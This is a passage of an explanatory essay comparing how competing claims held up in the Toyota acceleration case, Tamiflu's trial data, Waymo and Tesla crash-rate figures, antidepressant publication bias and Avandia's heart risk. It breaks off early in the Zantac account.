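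NASA had looked for evidence that the electronics caused the accelerations drivers complained of, and found none. Barr argued that the software could cause unintended acceleration and probably had in Bookout's case. Both could be right, because a fault of this kind may leave no trace. NASA therefore couldn't rule it out, and Barr couldn't show that it had occurred in Bookout's car. Neither produced a rate, and the code would look the same whether the fault occurred once in a hundred million miles or once in a hundred billion.

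The regulator paid for NASA's work and the plaintiffs' lawyers paid for Barr's, so each conclusion suited the side that paid for it, as we would expect from Murrie's experiment. Readers can't allow for that by checking the evidence, as they normally could, because Barr's full report and the code are confidential. The public has only his testimony and slides.

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. The company settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, then began settling hundreds of similar claims without accepting that its electronics were to blame. Jurors in a civil case need only find a defect more likely than not, and these jurors heard about one crash. Before the trial, the National Academies had reviewed the regulator's work and judged that the complaints, crash recorder data and NASA's findings justified closing the investigation. Drivers pressing the wrong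 pedal probably caused most of the crashes that weren't caused by floor mats or sticking pedals. People still dispute whether software caused any of the rest, and those best placed to know have signed confidentiality agreements.

### Four years of asking for Tamiflu's trial reports

Governments stockpiled Tamiflu (oseltamivir), a flu drug made by the Swiss company Roche, in case of a pandemic. Britain alone spent £424 million on it. One argument for stockpiling was that the drug kept people out of hospital. *Impact of Oseltamivir Treatment on Influenza-Related Lower Respiratory Tract Complications and Hospitalizations* (Kaiser, Wat and colleagues, 2003) pooled ten Roche trials and reported that hospital admissions fell from 1.7% of patients to 0.7%. Most of its authors worked for Roche, and eight of the ten trials had never appeared in full in a journal.

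A Cochrane team led by Tom Jefferson had relied on that analysis in an earlier review. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, asked how the team could trust eight trials that it hadn't seen. The team had no good answer and asked Roche for the data. Roche offered access under a secrecy agreement, which the researchers refused to sign, and then sent partial reports. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, joined the campaign and published the correspondence. The European drug regulator released some of the documents in 2011. Roche handed over the full reports in 2013 without a court order, apparently more because of four years of bad publicity than because of the original request.

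These documents, which drug companies write for regulators, are far longer than journal articles and include the trial's protocol and detailed tables of results. The team could use them to check what each trial had set out to measure and how it had defined complications such as pneumonia. *Neuraminidase Inhibitors for Preventing and Treating Influenza in Healthy Adults and Children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The drug caused one extra case of nausea for every 28 adults treated and one of vomiting for every 22. The team found no significant effect on hospital admissions. Britain's National Institute for Health Research, a public body, funded the work.

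*Oseltamivir Treatment for Influenza in Adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) also reanalysed the trials, using individual-level data that Roche supplied. A foundation that had received a grant from Roche funded the work. The paper reported that Tamiflu cut hospital admissions from 1.7% to 0.6%, close to the original claim.

The two teams agreed about symptoms. Among everyone who enrolled, Dobson's team found a benefit of 17.8 hours, only an hour more than Jefferson's. They disagreed about admissions mainly because they counted different patients. Dobson's headline result covered only people whose tests confirmed flu, about two-thirds of those enrolled. The argument for this is that a flu drug can't help people who don't have flu. Jefferson's team counted everyone, because doctors usually prescribe before they know who is infected. It also argued that Tamiflu may suppress the antibodies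 that some of the tests looked for, in which case fewer treated patients would count as infected, and the treated and untreated groups would no longer be comparable.

The results also conflicted less than the headlines suggested. Jefferson's confidence interval for the drug's effect on admissions ran from 0.9 percentage points fewer to 0.8 points more. Dobson found a drop of 1.1 points among infected patients. If the drug did nothing for the uninfected, that would be a drop of about 0.7 points among everyone enrolled, which is within Jefferson's interval. Jefferson's team had shown that the evidence for fewer admissions was weak, but they hadn't ruled out an effect. Dobson's estimate was based on only about 30 admissions.

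More trials have since favoured Jefferson's side. Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues pooled 15 trials with 6,295 infected patients in *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (2023). They counted only confirmed cases, as Dobson's team had, and still found no significant reduction in admissions (risk ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.47 to 1.27). Tamiflu might still prevent some admissions among flu patients treated at home, but the cut of about two-thirds that Roche's trials seemed to show now looks much too large. Opening the files showed how little evidence supported that claim, but the trials were too small to record enough admissions to settle the question.

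## Whose numbers on automated driving have held up?

Developers, critics and outside analysts have all published figures on automated driving based on the same federal crash reports, which makes it a good field for comparing them. Waymo's figures on ordinary crashes have held up well. Tesla's critics were right that its headline claims didn't hold up, but some of those critics later published crash rates with similar faults.

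Companies file the crash reports under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA introduced in 2021. A company must report a crash if the vehicle's automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). At first, driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact that might have caused damage. In June 2025 NHTSA moved the threshold closer to the one for police reports of human drivers' crashes. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects, not to compare crash rates.

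### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

The federal reports don't include mileage, but Waymo voluntarily publishes its own. Its safety page lists 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human comparator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
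| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the federal reports. For human drivers, it uses police records and official mileage estimates from the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and anything that isn't a passenger vehicle, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. For the injury row, it raises the human rate because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes.

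That last correction favours Waymo, but without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. In the airbag row, which has no such correction, Waymo's rate is also 82% lower. The serious-injury row is less precise than it looks, since it compares about 3 Waymo crashes with the 58 that human drivers would have had.

The choice of human benchmark matters much more in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human injury rate there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo used the denser streets its taxis serve. Waymo's injury rate in the city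 is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below the IIHS one. Waymo's benchmark is better in principle, because a taxi should be compared with people driving on the same streets. It also makes Waymo look best, so it helps that Waymo publishes the local data needed to redo the adjustment.

Waymo's staff have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) found 79% fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The reduction in injury crashes barely changed while the mileage grew about eightfold and the service spread to new cities. If Waymo had picked a lucky early result, the gap would probably have shrunk as the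 miles accumulated. Reviewers can check the method but not whether the company has reported every crash.

### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, took part in two studies that used liability claims instead of police records. The studies compared claims that other people made against Waymo for damage or injury with those made against human drivers from the same zip codes. According to Waymo, the first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims. The second covered about 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

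The second study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more safety equipment than the average car. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so having newer cars explains little of its advantage.

The Swiss Re studies weren't really independent. Four of the second study's six authors (Gode, Scanlon, Chen and Victor) are also listed with Waymo addresses on the paper by Kusano and colleagues. Swiss Re may also hope to sell cover to driverless fleets. The studies are still useful because insurance claims have different weaknesses from police reports. For example, the owner of a dented car may claim for the repair even if nobody called the police.

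### IIHS checks the crashes itself

In July 2026 the insurer-funded IIHS published the best outside check so far. Teoh and colleagues started with all federal records on driverless-car companies from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed crashes that had no counterpart in police data.

| What the researchers kept | Number left |
|---|---|
| All records | 1,692 |
| One record per incident | 977 |
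| Real crashes on public roads with the automation on and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, report to police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Those involving Waymo vehicles with no human driver | 64 |

The step from 736 to 159 required judgement. The researchers read each company's description of the crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't belong to a well-known company. They always counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but usually not those in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted the 79 "maybe" cases as reportable, which makes the driverless cars' record look worse.

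Waymo's 64 crashes happened over 49.957 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways, had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower.

The Waymo count alone gives a rough margin of error, because the human count is so large that chance hardly affects it. The relative error on 64 crashes is about 1.96/√64, or 24.5%, so the count could plausibly have been from 48 to 80. That gives a rate of 0.97 to 1.60 per million, or 61% to 76% below the human rate. The published interval is almost the same, at 60% to 75%.

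| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result means very little because Waymo had only 2 crashes there, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city and reports an injury-crash rate 84% below its human comparator. San Francisco's 35% is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 56%, and it may understate the advantage because the human comparison includes suburban driving, which is easier than driving a taxi downtown.

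If human drivers had covered Waymo's miles in each city, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer. This comparison accounts for either side doing more of its driving in safer cities.

### How much could be wrong with the 68%?

The most obvious weakness is the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. Before they applied it, driverless Waymos had 372 crashes in the sample, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% higher than the human police-reported rate. After they applied it, the Waymo rate was 68% lower than the human one, so the result depends on that judgement being roughly right.

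The researchers' sorting of crashes doesn't need to be exactly right for Waymo's rate to be below the human rate. The two rates would match at about 203 Waymo crashes, which would require the researchers to have wrongly discarded 139 of the 308 they left out. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, repeated the exercise using an AI model to read the descriptions, and classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% at IIHS. Raising Waymo's count in proportion gives about 79 crashes, still 61% below the human rate.

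Teoh and colleagues suggest that their method was conservative, because police involvement appears in the records of only 68% of the crashes they judged reportable. But it also appears in 16% of the much larger group they discarded. Together, these shares imply about 180 crashes with some police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they kept. If driverless Waymos followed the same pattern, their rate would be about 59% below the human one. This suggests that 68% is a fair central estimate rather than a cautious one, though it isn't a correction, because police involvement doesn't always produce a police report.

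The Phoenix comparison also has problems. Arizona's damage threshold for police reports was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which raises the human crash rate there. The official estimate of how much people drive in Phoenix also fell by 18% in 2024, perhaps because of a data error. But the reporting of injury crashes doesn't depend on a damage threshold, and Waymo's rate for those was 81% lower than the human rate in Phoenix too.

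Empty cars affect the injury figures more. Nearly half the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang found that somebody was injured in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes. Among the driverless crashes with a passenger aboard, the rate was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap between the driverless and human injury rates. They can't explain the overall drop in crashes, though, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

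### What still came from Waymo

IIHS chose what to compare Waymo against and how severe a crash had to be to count, but Waymo supplied the mileage. Other driverless-car companies release little or no mileage data, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates. Waymo's rate would match that of human drivers only if it had driven about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it reported. Overstatement on that scale seems unlikely, but outsiders would have trouble detecting a small exaggeration.

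Waymo also wrote the crash descriptions, and their wording can sway a reader. Jang used an AI model to process descriptions of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact implied that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. The model's output matched the contact data in only 7, because it tended to follow the company's account. The IIHS researchers read the same kind of descriptions, so their finding that driverless cars seldom cause crashes deserves more caution than their finding on how often crashes happen.

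Companies don't always report honestly, either. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California's regulators concluded that Cruise had been less than truthful about the crash, according to Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. NHTSA also took action against Cruise for failing to report the crash fully. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), a San Francisco study, used the same measure for both companies and found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human ride-hail drivers and a significantly higher one for Cruise. Waymo's record therefore doesn't show that driverless cars in general are safe.

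IIHS also has some ties to Waymo. Teoh and Kidd had worked with Waymo staff on the RAVE checklist, and Waymo's safety page includes praise from IIHS's chief research officer for Waymo's openness. Those ties are less worrying because IIHS explained its method clearly enough for a sceptic to follow each step and change the assumptions.

### Waymo's critics and the death rate

Six months before the IIHS study, Zipper interviewed several researchers who doubted Waymo's safety claims. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan said he hadn't seen an unbiased, transparent analysis and didn't have the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes crash and location data, which is true, though it doesn't release everything its cars record. Liu also thought it unfair to compare taxis on slow city streets with people who drive on highways. IIHS partly addressed this by excluding freeways, but about half of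 Waymo's crashes were still on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

Another objection is that the software changes. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested companies restart their safety count after each major update, because a bad update could make the cars much more dangerous overnight. Restarting so often would leave too few miles to measure rare events. But Koopman's concern is reasonable, since a recent deterioration could go unnoticed for some time in a total of 271 million miles.

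The most alarming figure in Zipper's article was Waymo's death rate. Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though it wasn't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that this is a higher rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. At the average rate, we would expect 1.6 deaths in that distance, compared with Waymo's 2.

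The comparison also repeats the mismatch between crashes and crashed vehicles that Waymo's staff had complained about. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles. At that rate they would have had 2.8 in 127 million miles, so Waymo's two look slightly better than average. Neither version is informative with so few events. Raifman and Koopman both said that Waymo hadn't driven far enough for a clear answer, which Koopman thought would take around 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths.

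So Zipper's headline is still correct for deaths, but the IIHS study has largely answered it for ordinary crashes. Crash rates also miss some harms, such as the serious harm a car may do by holding up an ambulance. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that NHTSA had documented driverless cars blocking ambulances and driving into emergency scenes. Waymo also recalled its taxis twice within about a month, once because they might drive onto flooded roads and once because they might enter closed freeway construction zones.

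### Tesla's "10 times safer"

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said that a car using FSD was 10 times safer. The company's chair repeated the claim that November at the meeting where shareholders approved a pay package of up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk. Reuters examined the figure in May 2026, in an article that Carrier Management republished.

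The biggest error was comparing crashes of different severity. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal data on all crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow. Many crashes disable a car without setting off an airbag, so the comparison made human drivers look much worse. The federal data included airbag crashes, so Tesla could have made the right comparison. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, did so for Reuters, and Tesla's advantage fell from 10 times to about three. Two other researchers checked the calculation.

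Benedetti warned that even a factor of three wasn't a real estimate of the benefit. The average Tesla was 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, so many of the cars in the comparison lacked automatic emergency braking and other recent safety features. Tesla had also combined FSD with Autopilot, an older system for highways, where crashes are rarer. And it counted a crash only if FSD was on in the five seconds before impact, while the federal order uses 30 seconds. If the system steers towards danger and the driver takes control six seconds before the crash, Tesla's method leaves the crash out.

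In November 2025 Tesla stopped including the Autopilot miles and lowered its claim to seven times, but it kept the airbag comparison. If the same threefold correction applies, seven times becomes a little over two. By November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post in a newsletter critical of the company.

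Koopman made most of these objections in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, six months before Reuters did. He also found a fairer comparison in Tesla's own report. Teslas using FSD went about 8.9 million miles between major collisions, 1.8 times the roughly 5 million miles for Teslas that people drove themselves with the car's other safety features working. Fleet age and the airbag rule matter much less in this comparison because both groups are Teslas.

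Even that could disappear on closer inspection. People choose when to switch FSD on, and they may avoid it in glare, heavy traffic or other difficult conditions. The worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them to Tesla, and Koopman knew of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. He concluded that nobody could tell from Tesla's report whether FSD makes driving safer or more dangerous.

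Koopman has a history as a critic and testified for the plaintiffs in the Toyota case, and some of his objections are weaker than others. One of the weaker ones compares Tesla's baseline, which has more major collisions per mile off the highway than on it, with federal data, which show more deaths per mile on rural roads than on urban ones. Koopman treats the difference as a 5.7-fold discrepancy, but "rural" doesn't mean "highway", and crashes and deaths needn't follow the same pattern because rural crashes are often deadlier due to higher speeds. His main objections don't depend on this comparison, and Benedetti's calculation has since confirmed that the airbag mismatch was large.

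In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever checked Tesla's claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They wanted the agency to require every company to report its mileage and to explain why it let Tesla redact crash details. Most of the letter's criticisms come from Reuters and Koopman, so it adds political pressure but little new evidence. Because the Dutch approval file is sealed, outsiders can't check whether Tesla relied on similar figures with European regulators.

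### Critics' estimates for Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service is separate from the FSD that its customers use. It began in Austin in June 2025 with a human monitor in each car. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, estimated that the taxis had one crash every 55,000 miles. Since Americans have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, it wrote that the taxis were crashing nine times as often as human drivers. It then acknowledged that including unreported crashes would bring the human figure closer to one every 200,000 miles. By that measure, the taxis were crashing less than four times as often.

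By January 2026 the count was 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Fortune (2026) reported that this was either four or eight times the human rate, depending on the baseline. The higher figure again used one crash per 500,000 miles, a flawed baseline because it counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Nationally, a vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, and using that rate cuts the ratio to about five.

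The critics' other mistake was to compare all of Tesla's reported crashes with only the human crashes that reached the police, the reverse of Tesla's own mistake. IIHS found that 22% of other companies' crashes were serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, about 3 would count, and the rate would be about 3.8 per million miles, close to the 3.5 for human drivers in Austin.

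The share is probably higher than 22%, because NHTSA had raised its reporting threshold days before Tesla's service began. If all 14 crashes were reportable, the taxis crashed about five times as often as people in Austin. The evidence at the time was therefore consistent with a crash rate anywhere from roughly equal to people's to five times as high, and the wide margin of error on 14 crashes adds further uncertainty. Critics could fairly add that the monitors should have prevented some crashes, so even an equal rate would be unimpressive.

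Some critics stretched the estimate further. In *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service*, DSHR (2026) raised it from four times to six because a New York study had found that taxi drivers crash a third less than other motorists. A reader's comment below the post quotes a claim that FSD crashes 187 times as often as people. That figure comes from counting every urgent takeover by a driver as a crash, even though drivers take over to prevent crashes.

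Other reports give a crash count without the miles driven. In November 2026, two months after the launch of Tesla's purpose-built taxi, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) put its total at eight. That would be a terrible record over 100,000 miles but a good one over 10 million.

The newest data are more useful. Motorhead counted 24 crashes by Tesla's taxis in nearly 2 million miles without a monitor in the car, or about 12 per million. Waymo's rate is a better comparison than any human rate, because both companies report their crashes to NHTSA. Waymo had 7.4 crashes per million miles after IIHS discarded about a quarter of all incidents as irrelevant, but before it removed the minor crashes. Discarding the same share of Tesla's crashes would lower its rate to about 9. With so few crashes, the remaining gap could be chance, but Waymo was reporting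 under older, stricter rules, which should have made its rate look worse. This is weak evidence that Tesla's taxis crash more often than Waymo's did, and it doesn't show that they crash more often than people.

Tesla is partly to blame for the poor estimates. It initially redacted the description of every robotaxi crash, so outsiders couldn't tell a scraped kerb from a dangerous collision. It later released those descriptions, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a post on a car-accessory seller's blog. Motorhead used such descriptions to identify five crashes in which a remote human operator was driving, although Tesla had reported the automation as engaged in all five.

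### The Dawn Project and the school buses

The Dawn Project, a campaign group, bought advertisements during the 2023 and 2024 Super Bowls that showed Teslas on FSD failing to stop for school buses with flashing lights. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, runs Green Hills Software, which sells software to the car industry, so he also has a commercial interest in which software carmakers choose.

Later evidence supported the group's specific claim. Five former Tesla employees told Reuters that teams inside the company had worked on FSD's trouble with school buses, and two said they had seen clips similar to the ones in the advertisements. Reuters didn't see the clips, but the former employees had no obvious connection to O'Dowd's business.

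The videos in the advertisements proved that a Tesla could drive past a stopped school bus, but measuring how often this happened would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars had met. Waymo, whose crash figures have held up best, issued a recall in December 2025 because its taxis were also driving past stopped school buses.

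## Whose numbers on medicines have held up?

Outsiders who study automated driving depend on whatever mileage the companies choose to publish, but drug regulators can demand more. Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it has to give the FDA its plan for each trial and then the results, including the raw data. This section examines how much that access helps, using four disputes. In the first, journal articles made antidepressants look more effective than they were. In the other three, critics published alarming figures about a diabetes drug, a heartburn drug and statins, and later evidence has supported some of those figures much more than others.

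### Antidepressants

Most doctors learn about drugs from journals, not from the FDA's files. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with FDA reviews for 12 antidepressants. Drug companies had sponsored all 74 trials, which involved 12,564 patients. Turner had once reviewed drugs for the FDA. For the eight older drugs, his team used paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The reviews for the other four were on the agency's website.

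| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have found 48 of them (94%) positive, but the FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive.

The FDA's verdict is the better guide because each company had to name its main outcome before the trial began, and the agency's statisticians reran the analysis. In the 11 trials that the FDA judged unfavourable but journal articles presented as positive, the main outcome had not reached statistical significance. The articles emphasised another result that had, and nine of them omitted the main outcome.

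Turner and colleagues measured the drugs' advantage over placebo in standard deviations. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. A randomly chosen patient on the drug would do better than a randomly chosen patient on placebo about 59% of the time according to the FDA's data, and 61% according to the journals. The published trials alone had an effect of 0.37 in the FDA's data, so roughly 0.06 of the difference came from leaving trials out and 0.04 from how the articles presented the published ones.

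Each of the 12 antidepressants still beat placebo when Turner's team pooled all of its trials, including the unpublished ones, though some critics have used findings about unpublished trials to argue that the drugs don't work. The team couldn't tell whether companies had not submitted the missing trials or journals had turned them down. It also slightly overcounted the unpublished trials, because it ignored articles that covered several trials at once.

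Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 30 trials, 15 were positive, and journals reported all of them accurately. Journals also accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs on a slightly revised count. The inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the team counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

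Five of the six unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone, and the two newest drugs had no missing or altered trials. In 2005 leading journals began to refuse trials not registered in advance, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory. Turner and colleagues think these changes probably played a major part in the improvement, though four drugs are a small sample and companies were also facing lawsuits and bad publicity. Enforcement has been weak. By the time of the 2022 paper, the US government had not collected the more than $5 billion in fines it could have from sponsors who had not posted their results.

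Both studies concern benefits. The same researchers had earlier found that journal articles on the older drugs often reported serious harms incompletely, or in ways that didn't match the FDA's information. Nobody has shown that the reporting of harms has improved as much as the reporting of benefits.

### Avandia and heart attacks

The next dispute was over Avandia (rosiglitazone), a GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) diabetes drug whose sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006. It arose partly because GSK had to post summaries of its trials online, which gave outsiders a way to study the drug. The company had agreed to post them to settle a 2004 lawsuit in which New York's attorney general accused it of concealing unfavourable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children.

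The FDA approved Avandia (rosiglitazone) because it lowers blood sugar, and the early trials were too small to measure its effect on the heart. Nissen and Wolski (2007) pooled 42 trials in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*. They found 35 of the trials through GSK's website, and 26 of those 35 had not been published in a journal. Patients on Avandia had 43% higher odds of a heart attack, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%.

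Nissen and Wolski compared patients only with others in the same trial, which is the right approach because the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. One trial that lasted for years had twice as many people in its comparison groups as on Avandia, while the shorter trials generally had more on Avandia. Adding everyone together therefore gives the comparison group more time in which to have heart attacks. For that reason, the raw counts don't contradict the finding, even though they show a slightly lower rate on Avandia (86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients, or 0.55%) than in the comparison groups (72 among 12,283, or 0.59%).

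Their estimate was still fragile. They acknowledged that reclassifying a few events could change it, and that without data on individual patients, they couldn't check whether each heart attack was real. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, warned that when events are this scarce, the estimate can vary substantially with the statistical method.

Nissen's clinic had received research money from many drug companies, including Takeda, which made Avandia's main rival, Actos. He gave his own consulting fees to charity. GSK sold Avandia and held the patient records.

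An FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that the evidence pointed to a higher heart risk with Avandia, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs. In September 2010 the agency restricted Avandia to patients who were already doing well on it or for whom other drugs had not worked, and European regulators suspended it. Between January and October that year, the number of Americans filling prescriptions for it roughly halved, from 235,500 to about 119,000, according to the FDA (2011).

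Meanwhile GSK had finished RECORD, a trial of about 4,450 patients that European regulators had requested in 2000. It found no significant increase in heart attacks compared with two standard diabetes drugs. But patients and doctors knew who was taking Avandia, and FDA advisers worried that the researchers had missed events or mishandled them. The FDA made GSK pay for a re-adjudication. Doctors at the Duke Clinical Research Institute, who did not know which drug each patient had taken, judged again whether each recorded event was a heart attack, a stroke or something else.

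*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Duke team searched the original records for every possible event and reviewed more than 2,200 of them. The team attributed 184 deaths to heart disease or unknown causes, compared with the original committee's 131, but the additional deaths occurred in both treatment groups and the comparison between the drugs hardly changed.

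| Estimate | Heart attacks on Avandia | Heart attacks in comparison group | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 trials | 86 | 72 | 1.43 | 1.03 to 1.98 |
| RECORD, original count | 64 | 56 | 1.14 | 0.80 to 1.63 |
| RECORD, Duke's count | 68 | 60 | 1.13 | 0.80 to 1.59 |

Re-adjudication can correct misjudged events but can't recover unrecorded ones. If a doctor who knew a patient was on Avandia dismissed chest pain, or took it more seriously than usual, Duke could not undo that. Its reviewers also judged that 35% of the events had too little documentation for a confident decision. Several members of the team, including Mahaffey, had received money from GSK, and researchers from the original trial helped write the paper.

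RECORD did not refute Nissen and Wolski, either. Duke's interval includes a 43% increase. A trial with two equal groups needs about 245 heart attacks to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size, and RECORD had 128. Mahaffey and colleagues wrote that the definitive test would be a large trial in which neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking which drug. GSK had started one, called TIDE, but the FDA had put it on hold.

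The FDA lifted most of the restrictions on Avandia in November 2013. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug division, said the agency's level of concern was "considerably reduced", according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). The FDA (2015) later explained that the data "did not demonstrate an increased risk of heart attack" compared with standard drugs. That statement is accurate, but weaker than saying the data had ruled out an increase. Husten (2013), in *Report on the RECORD Trial Released*, predicted that critics would be unlikely to accept the new result.

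GSK later opened its individual-level data to outside researchers. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used patient records from 33 trials with 21,156 patients. In 26 of the 29 trials that earlier analysts had known only from summaries, the patient records contained more heart attacks than the summaries did. Yet the estimated increase in risk was smaller, at 17%, with an interval from an 8% decrease to a 51% increase. It fell to 9% when the team added trials for which it had only summaries. Across all the methods the team tried, the increase ranged from 7% to 30%, and the method that Nissen and Wolski had used gave the highest figure.

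The 43% estimate was therefore probably too high, but a smaller increase is still quite possible. The evidence on heart failure is much clearer. Wallach and colleagues found that Avandia raised the odds of it by 54%, and in RECORD they counted 119 cases on Avandia and 61 in the comparison group. The FDA had warned about heart failure since 2001, and neither side seriously disputed the risk.

The reanalysis itself undercounted deaths in four trials. After publication, Thomas Marciniak, who had criticised RECORD when he worked at the FDA, questioned the reanalysis's counts. Wallach, Krumholz and Ross (2021) admitted their error in *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data*. They suspected GSK had sent an incomplete file of deaths for one of the trials, but they couldn't check, because their agreement with GSK had expired, the company had moved its data to another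 platform, and they could no longer open their own working files.

Even with the files, the researchers might not have found a single right answer. For one trial, GSK's full report and the public registry both listed 15 deaths, but the patient data contained 14. The researchers' funding also came from varied sources. Krumholz and Ross had received support from two other health-product companies, and law firms had paid Krumholz for work on lawsuits over other products.

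The most lasting result was a rule change that made companies gather the evidence that had been missing for Avandia. From 2008 the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to show before approval that any increase in heart risk was below 80%. It could require further trials if they had not ruled out an increase of 30%.

### Zantac and the overheated tablets

Critics of Avandia could not do much without GSK's records. Anybody could buy the heartburn drug ranitidine, best known as Zantac, and test it.

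Valisure, a small American online pharmacy, tested medicines and sold the ones that passed, so it gained customers when people distrusted other suppliers. In September 2019 it petitioned the FDA to recall ranitidine. It reported finding more than 3 million nanograms of NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, in a single tablet. The FDA's limit is 96 nanograms a day.

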